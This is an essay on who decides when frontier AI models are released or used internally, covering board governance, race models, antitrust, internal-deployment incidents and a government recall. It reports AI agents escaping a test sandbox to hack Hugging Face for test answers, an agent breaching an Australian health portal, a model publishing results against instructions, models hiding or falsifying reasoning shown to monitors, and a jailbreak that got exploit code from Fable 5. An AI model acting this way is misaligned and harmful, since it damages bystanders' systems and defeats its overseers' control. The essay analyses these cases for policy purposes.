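The Trust's majority has also been fragile. Its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to a forum comment by the business ethicist Kingston. One of the four appointees resigned in May, and the Trust had still not filled the seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy left three Trust appointees among six directors, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

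According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The people who gain most from a release can therefore override trustees who gain nothing from it. The founders also have a separate share with 50.1% of the general vote, which protects them from impatient outside investors. This helps if the founders want to be more cautious than the market, but not if they want to rush. Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank.

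Formal power can also be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th for not being "consistently candid". Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, and many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Most of the directors behind the firing left. The dispute was not about a release, and a later outside review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. But a board that blocked a lucrative release against the chief executive's wishes would face the same staff and investors.

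OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the company, so unlike Anthropic's Trust it gets richer when the company does. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a release. After the reorganisation, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had a seat on the company's board. When the Associated Press asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to say, citing confidentiality. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 in September 2026, but by then its models had attacked outside organisations.

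Equity rules target people's motives. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares doesn't change the chance of failure at which a release would break even for them, because a founder who keeps a fifth of any gain in the shares' value also bears only a fifth of any loss. The pledge can, though, make money matter less relative to conscience and reputation. It doesn't change a founder's belief that the company's success is good for the world, which is also a reason to favour release.

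In its exit agreements, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms in May 2024, after Vox reported them.

Whistleblower laws now offer some protection. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of frontier models from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the two OpenAI employees had already reached the top executives, and they needed someone who could act on the warning and had no release date to meet.

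## Does the least cautious developer set the bar for everyone?

Developers care about release dates partly because a rival may release first. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

Competition could lower the bar in two ways. In a race, a careful developer lowers its standards to keep up. In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, several developers judge the same danger, and one of them will probably underestimate it and release its system, even if none of them has lowered its standards.

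### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

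A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

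If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any capabilities, including its own, they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth s, so it gains 0.01 × s. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier, which lowers its expected value by 0.01 × 0.5. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team whenever s is above 0.5, so both teams end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster.

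The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more knowledge of their capabilities usually increase the danger. Such knowledge gives a weak team reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival reason to hurry. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer that nearly one-in-five chance of success to certain defeat.

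In this version of the race, the closest rival limits how careful the leader can be, and a reckless team far behind has no effect. Lower enmity (e) also reduces the risk. For two fully informed teams with µ = 1, halving e cuts the risk from 67% to 42%.

Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is 1/6 for two fully informed teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both took full precautions, each would expect 1/2 but would be tempted to take fewer. A windfall clause, an advance promise to share enormous profits, might reduce that temptation by improving the loser's payoff.

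Real people also take risks in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option, even in the version where their own maximum risk was 90%. But the model has a single finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and several can make money at once. The model is more useful for explaining why competition reduces caution than for predicting by how much.

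### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes agents who all want what is best for everyone, so they are not rivals, and who differ only through random errors in judgement. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

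Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. To bring the figure for five developers down to 10%, each would need an error rate of about 2%.

Developers use similar tests, so their errors are probably not independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is between 10% and 41%. The arithmetic also applies only to dangers that any one of several developers could create, such as a model that makes hacking easy, and not to a fault found only in one company's product.

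Bostrom and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy:

1. The agents share their data and reasoning, so that the most optimistic one may discover its mistake.
2. Each agent discounts its own optimism. If it is the only one that wants to go ahead, that is itself evidence that it has overestimated the benefits. In one worked example, an agent sharing the decision with one other should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error. With four agents in all, it should exceed the full typical error.
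3. Each agent defers to the group, by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or guessing how a vote would go.

If the same five developers decided by majority vote, they would reach the wrong decision only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is under 1%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The halt lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February.

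Bostrom and colleagues see a problem with letting only those capable of acting vote. People who thought a technology too dangerous may never have developed it, leaving the optimists to vote. Millions of others who may be affected would also have no vote. If every developer had a veto instead, a single mistaken pessimist could block a good release.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also raises a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm so far. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. I find the objection more convincing for releases that a developer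 can withdraw, because withdrawal limits the harm from a mistaken release.

The race model and the unilateralist's curse seem to have opposite implications for sharing information. In the race model, learning how capable a rival is can lead a team to cut back on safety, while the curse implies that learning why a rival is worried can stop a team from making a mistake. Developers could share findings about dangers and keep their progress private, but the two overlap, because evidence that a model is good at hacking is also evidence of progress.

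### What companies have written about their rivals

Both mechanisms appear in company policy. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

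These are real conditions, but OpenAI could still meet them while lowering its bar towards a rival's. If the rival's model has already made a kind of attack easy, a second model with similar abilities adds little to the overall risk. Another developer could then apply the same reasoning to OpenAI.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

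According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions match theirs. It also promises to make a significant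 effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it doesn't commit to delaying a model to do this.

That leaves out a close race against careless competitors, where a promise to wait would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage but might also matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

### Would a unilateral promise make things safer?

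Armstrong and his co-authors did not study such promises, but their model can be used to estimate the effect of one. If one of two fully informed teams commits to total safety, again with µ = 1 and e = 1, the other team always wins. When the other team is ahead, it can take full precautions too and still win. When it is behind by 0.3, it only has to cut its safety to just under 0.7. It is behind half the time, by a third on average, so the promise reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%.

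If the other team takes no precautions whatever happens, the promise makes a disaster certain, while competing would lower the risk to 83%. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its rivals would ignore its caution. If they would respond to it, a pause could do a lot of good even though Anthropic would lose its lead.

Amodei believes that rivals do respond. In a public reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the "race to the top" works far better when the company behind it is at the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos. The model supports part of this, because one team's caution gives the other room to be careful, but caution has this effect even when the careful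 team loses.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

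The Center's charges against Anthropic include that the company dropped its pause commitments, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". People who signed the statement included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

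Anthropic defended itself in general terms over the following days. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had tried to show it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety.

The coalition is broad, but its members can hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead. More importantly, they point out that any developer can believe itself the safest and conclude that it ought to win. If several believe this, they all race, and at most one is right. Nate Soares, one of the signatories, accepts that the dilemma is hard, but argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force developers to race.

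### Signs of restraint

Developers don't always match the lowest bar. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few defensive partners in April 2026, although a wide release would probably have earned more. This is good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but weaker evidence about a close race, because a company with a lead risks less by waiting. OpenAI's Astra raised similar worries by August, so the restriction may have given defenders only a few extra months.

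On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This suggests that the leaders felt trapped in a race they would prefer to run more slowly. But agreeing in public is easy, and four days later ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) already reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's own release pause began only on 30 November.

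The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which counts against the idea that rivals ignore danger. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

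### Why open weights are different

Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Once weights are public, removing material from training has an advantage over running a filter on the developer's computers, because every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge but doesn't include the filter. But anyone with the weights, the data and enough computing power can train the missing skills back in.

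The unilateralist's curse is worst with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. If four developers hold back a dangerous ability and a fifth publishes the weights of a model that has it, the other four can no longer keep it from the public.

Published weights can also lower the bar at companies that, like Google, compare their models' risks with what rival models already allow. A temporary release affects that comparison only while it lasts, but downloaded weights affect it permanently. The least cautious developer therefore comes closest to setting the bar for everyone when it publishes weights, though only for abilities its own models have. If its models are months behind the best, restraint by the leaders still gives defenders those months to prepare.

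The French developer Mistral told Axios that open weights let businesses build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection to secrecy is fair, but safety controls added by responsible businesses do not restrain someone who downloads the same model to attack them.

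### What competitors may agree

An agreement to keep a common bar would address both the race and the curse, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever their motive, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

Under US antitrust law, safety is not a general excuse for agreements that limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models could face the same difficulty, since it would limit what they sell.

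Competitors have more freedom to develop safety standards together, especially if the process is open and each company decides for itself whether to adopt them. They can usually share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour, as long as they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law. EU law similarly bans restrictive agreements, but it exempts some that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

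A company can also slow down on its own and hope that others follow. Anthropic does this with its conditional promises, which tie its own policy to what competitors do without a contract between them. The majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend would be much riskier legally, because competitors would be voting on each other's products. White House approval alone would not make such a vote legal, but Congress could pass an exemption or set a minimum standard that every developer must meet.

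## Who decides when a model is used only inside the company?

A minimum standard for releases would not apply to a model that a company never releases, even though developers use such models internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that a company may keep a model internal permanently.

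### Why internal use counts as deployment

Internal models do real work, often with fewer restrictions than public ones. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff can also let a model change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Mistakes can therefore do more damage, and they can carry over into later models because companies use internal models to build the next ones.

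Users, journalists and rivals notice when a public model misbehaves, but outsiders learn about an internal model only if the company tells them or they find it on their own computers.

OpenAI describes internal use as deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts what happened when staff got limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record entries in a public contest cited it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access, making each of these decisions itself.

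OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards. On the same day, its investigators linked a different internal model to an attack on another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

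OpenAI had authorised a test to measure how well several models could hack, so its staff left off safeguards that would have held the models back. The agents (AI systems that can act on a computer) were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they got out and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not authorised this attack. In its account, OpenAI names nobody who approved the test or its restart after an outage in early July.

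From 10 July the agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and login details. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected, so the people harmed outside OpenAI were bystanders.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. By 21 July, OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public. People familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

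OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the team's discovery was, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in this test. It believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

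In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. A public version would probably have been safer than the one OpenAI was testing in private.

OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible standard for internal use because it favours stopping when staff are unsure, but OpenAI still sets and applies it.

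### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face found out quickly, but the Australian government did not learn for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

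| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
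| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Information Age calls it an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, but it's unclear from this whether the underlying model was also unreleased. Someone at OpenAI presumably authorised the research, but nothing suggests that anyone told the agent to break in.

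OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29 more to send the email. The Australian government then took another nine days to inform its own leaders.

The harm appears to have been small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had seen only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles also said the system had not "in any way" been compromised. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email telling the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

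Marles called the delay utterly unacceptable, and a government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law. The inquiry will consider whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). This may be hard to decide, since guilt under computer crime laws usually depends on what a person intended, and no person seems to have intended a break-in here.

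### What the law requires

California and the EU have both written rules that reach some internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a safety report on a model it keeps to itself. But a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight.

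California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. As Kwon and Casper point out, the law doesn't define what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and the office receives summaries without the test results behind them. The office therefore has little means of checking what a developer tells it. New York's law has nearly identical provisions on internal use.

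It is debatable whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company. According to Pistillo, the best argument that it does is that the Act applies to a company that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union". The European Commission's guidelines also list use in "internal processes" as one way of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system enters service. Kwon and Casper think the scientific exemption shouldn't cover AI that helps a company build commercial models. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for a model that runs in California.

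The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is stricter in one respect. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by their own definition.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover purely internal models? | Yes, for large developers | Probably, but disputed |
| When must the developer review risk? | Before "extensive" internal use | Throughout the model's life |
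| Must it stop if the risk is too high? | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, by its own criteria |
| What do officials receive? | Summaries of internal-use assessments | The safety framework; a detailed report only once the model is on the market |
| Who sees it? | Emergency Services staff who need to know | EU regulators |

California exempts the internal-use summaries from public records requests, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries.

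SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report either of the 2026 incidents. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth kind, but the Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't. The EU code's reporting provisions fit the Hugging Face attack better because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches even when the developer never releases the model.

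*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. But even if a regulator had received a perfect incident report, Hugging Face would not have learned from that alone who had attacked it.

### Is keeping a model inside safer?

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Mills reported that these models had also been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Sources said that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

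OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the example of Anthropic delaying the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. In these replies, neither company offered outsiders a say over internal use.

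Withholding a model protects the public from some dangers, because criminals can't use it through an ordinary account and fewer copies run in fewer places. But having no access to Internal Model 1 did not protect the people at Hugging Face. Withholding a model also lets the company keep its power for itself, including any advantage in research or business, while outside researchers lose the chance to find its faults.

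In the earlier example, the developer received 5 of the 10 in benefit and bore 50 of the 10,000 in harm. Suppose internal use cuts the harm to a tenth, and the developer still gains 5 from faster research while customers gain nothing. Society's break-even chance of failure rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% (5 / 1,005), so internal use is easier to justify than release. But if the developer still bears half of one percent of the harm, its own break-even chance rises from 9% to 50% (5 / 10), so it would still accept about 100 times too much risk.

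### Should internal use have its own bar?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, so rules that apply only from public release come too late. An assessment of the public version is also a poor guide to an internal version with weaker safeguards and more access. In other dangerous industries, regulation begins before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their plans to the regulator before they test a drug on people.

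The main practical objection to requiring approval for internal use is that nobody can say exactly when such use begins. Staff may try a model on small tasks, connect it to more tools and gradually come to depend on it, while engineers keep retraining it. Requiring approval for every change would stop ordinary research, but developers could easily avoid a rule that let them decide which changes mattered.

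Strict rules could also prevent developers from learning what they need to know. To measure a model's full hacking ability, for example, they have to remove some of its safeguards. OpenAI argues that limited, monitored use reveals failures that tests miss, and its experience with its long-running model supports this. Staff are few and identifiable, and a company can cut off their access faster than it can withdraw a public product.

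These are good reasons not to apply the standard for public release to internal use, but they don't justify having no outside standard. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, so a rule that applied only once use was "extensive" might not have covered it. A better trigger would be what the model can do and what it can access, such as the internet, the company's own code or the training of other models. OpenAI's new monitoring rules already work partly this way, since they apply to training and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

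A legal version could require containment and monitoring before such a run starts, and name the person who may restart it after an alarm. It could also set a deadline for telling anyone whose systems the model has entered. That deadline would hardly slow research, and it would have shortened the 29-day gap between OpenAI learning of the breach and the Australian government finding out.

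## What power do governments have to permit, block or recall a model?

No US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 the federal government still forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay another. At the start of that month, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary review, but the review did not exist yet.

### The voluntary federal review

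Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. Officials build classified tests of how well models can hack, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
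2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes as longer than a product cycle. The order also states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

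The secret threshold determines which models the government examines. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so developers still set their own. The tests cover only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The paper also warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

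Officials finished the framework by 1 August and went through it with selected companies three days later. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework requires secure storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and that officials from several agencies take part in the review.

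The order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

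The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. Hiding which models it reviews is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a public screening rule, based on computing power or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review while the tests stayed classified.

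### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic thought Fable was suitable for everyone because it had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests to find or exploit software flaws.

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government) and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

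Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

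At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties.

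US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone worldwide.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials told reporters that the jailbreak was the main reason, though they also had older complaints. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government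 asked.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, and the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A weaker account from Anthropic's side was that the company had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. A formal approval procedure would have produced a record of whether the government approved the release.

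### Was the recall justified?

Anthropic said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model. It later tested whether the jailbreak had given attackers anything new. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

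If these results are right, the recall barely reduced the danger. An attacker who lost access to Fable could use Kimi, which a US order to Anthropic could not restrict. The tests are Anthropic's own, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and was also unimpressed. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need to ask.

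The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues the opposite. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily get round them, Fable might pose the same danger. That is a good reason for a government to investigate a jailbreak urgently, and perhaps to suspend a model for a few days while it does. It doesn't show that this jailbreak was serious, and the government never published evidence that it was.

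The legal basis was also doubtful. The directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the government had relied on powers never designed for public AI systems used over the internet. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. But Anthropic complied within hours because it faced criminal penalties and had no time for a lawsuit. A government can therefore stop a model for weeks using a power that a court might not uphold.

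### How Fable came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks failed. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

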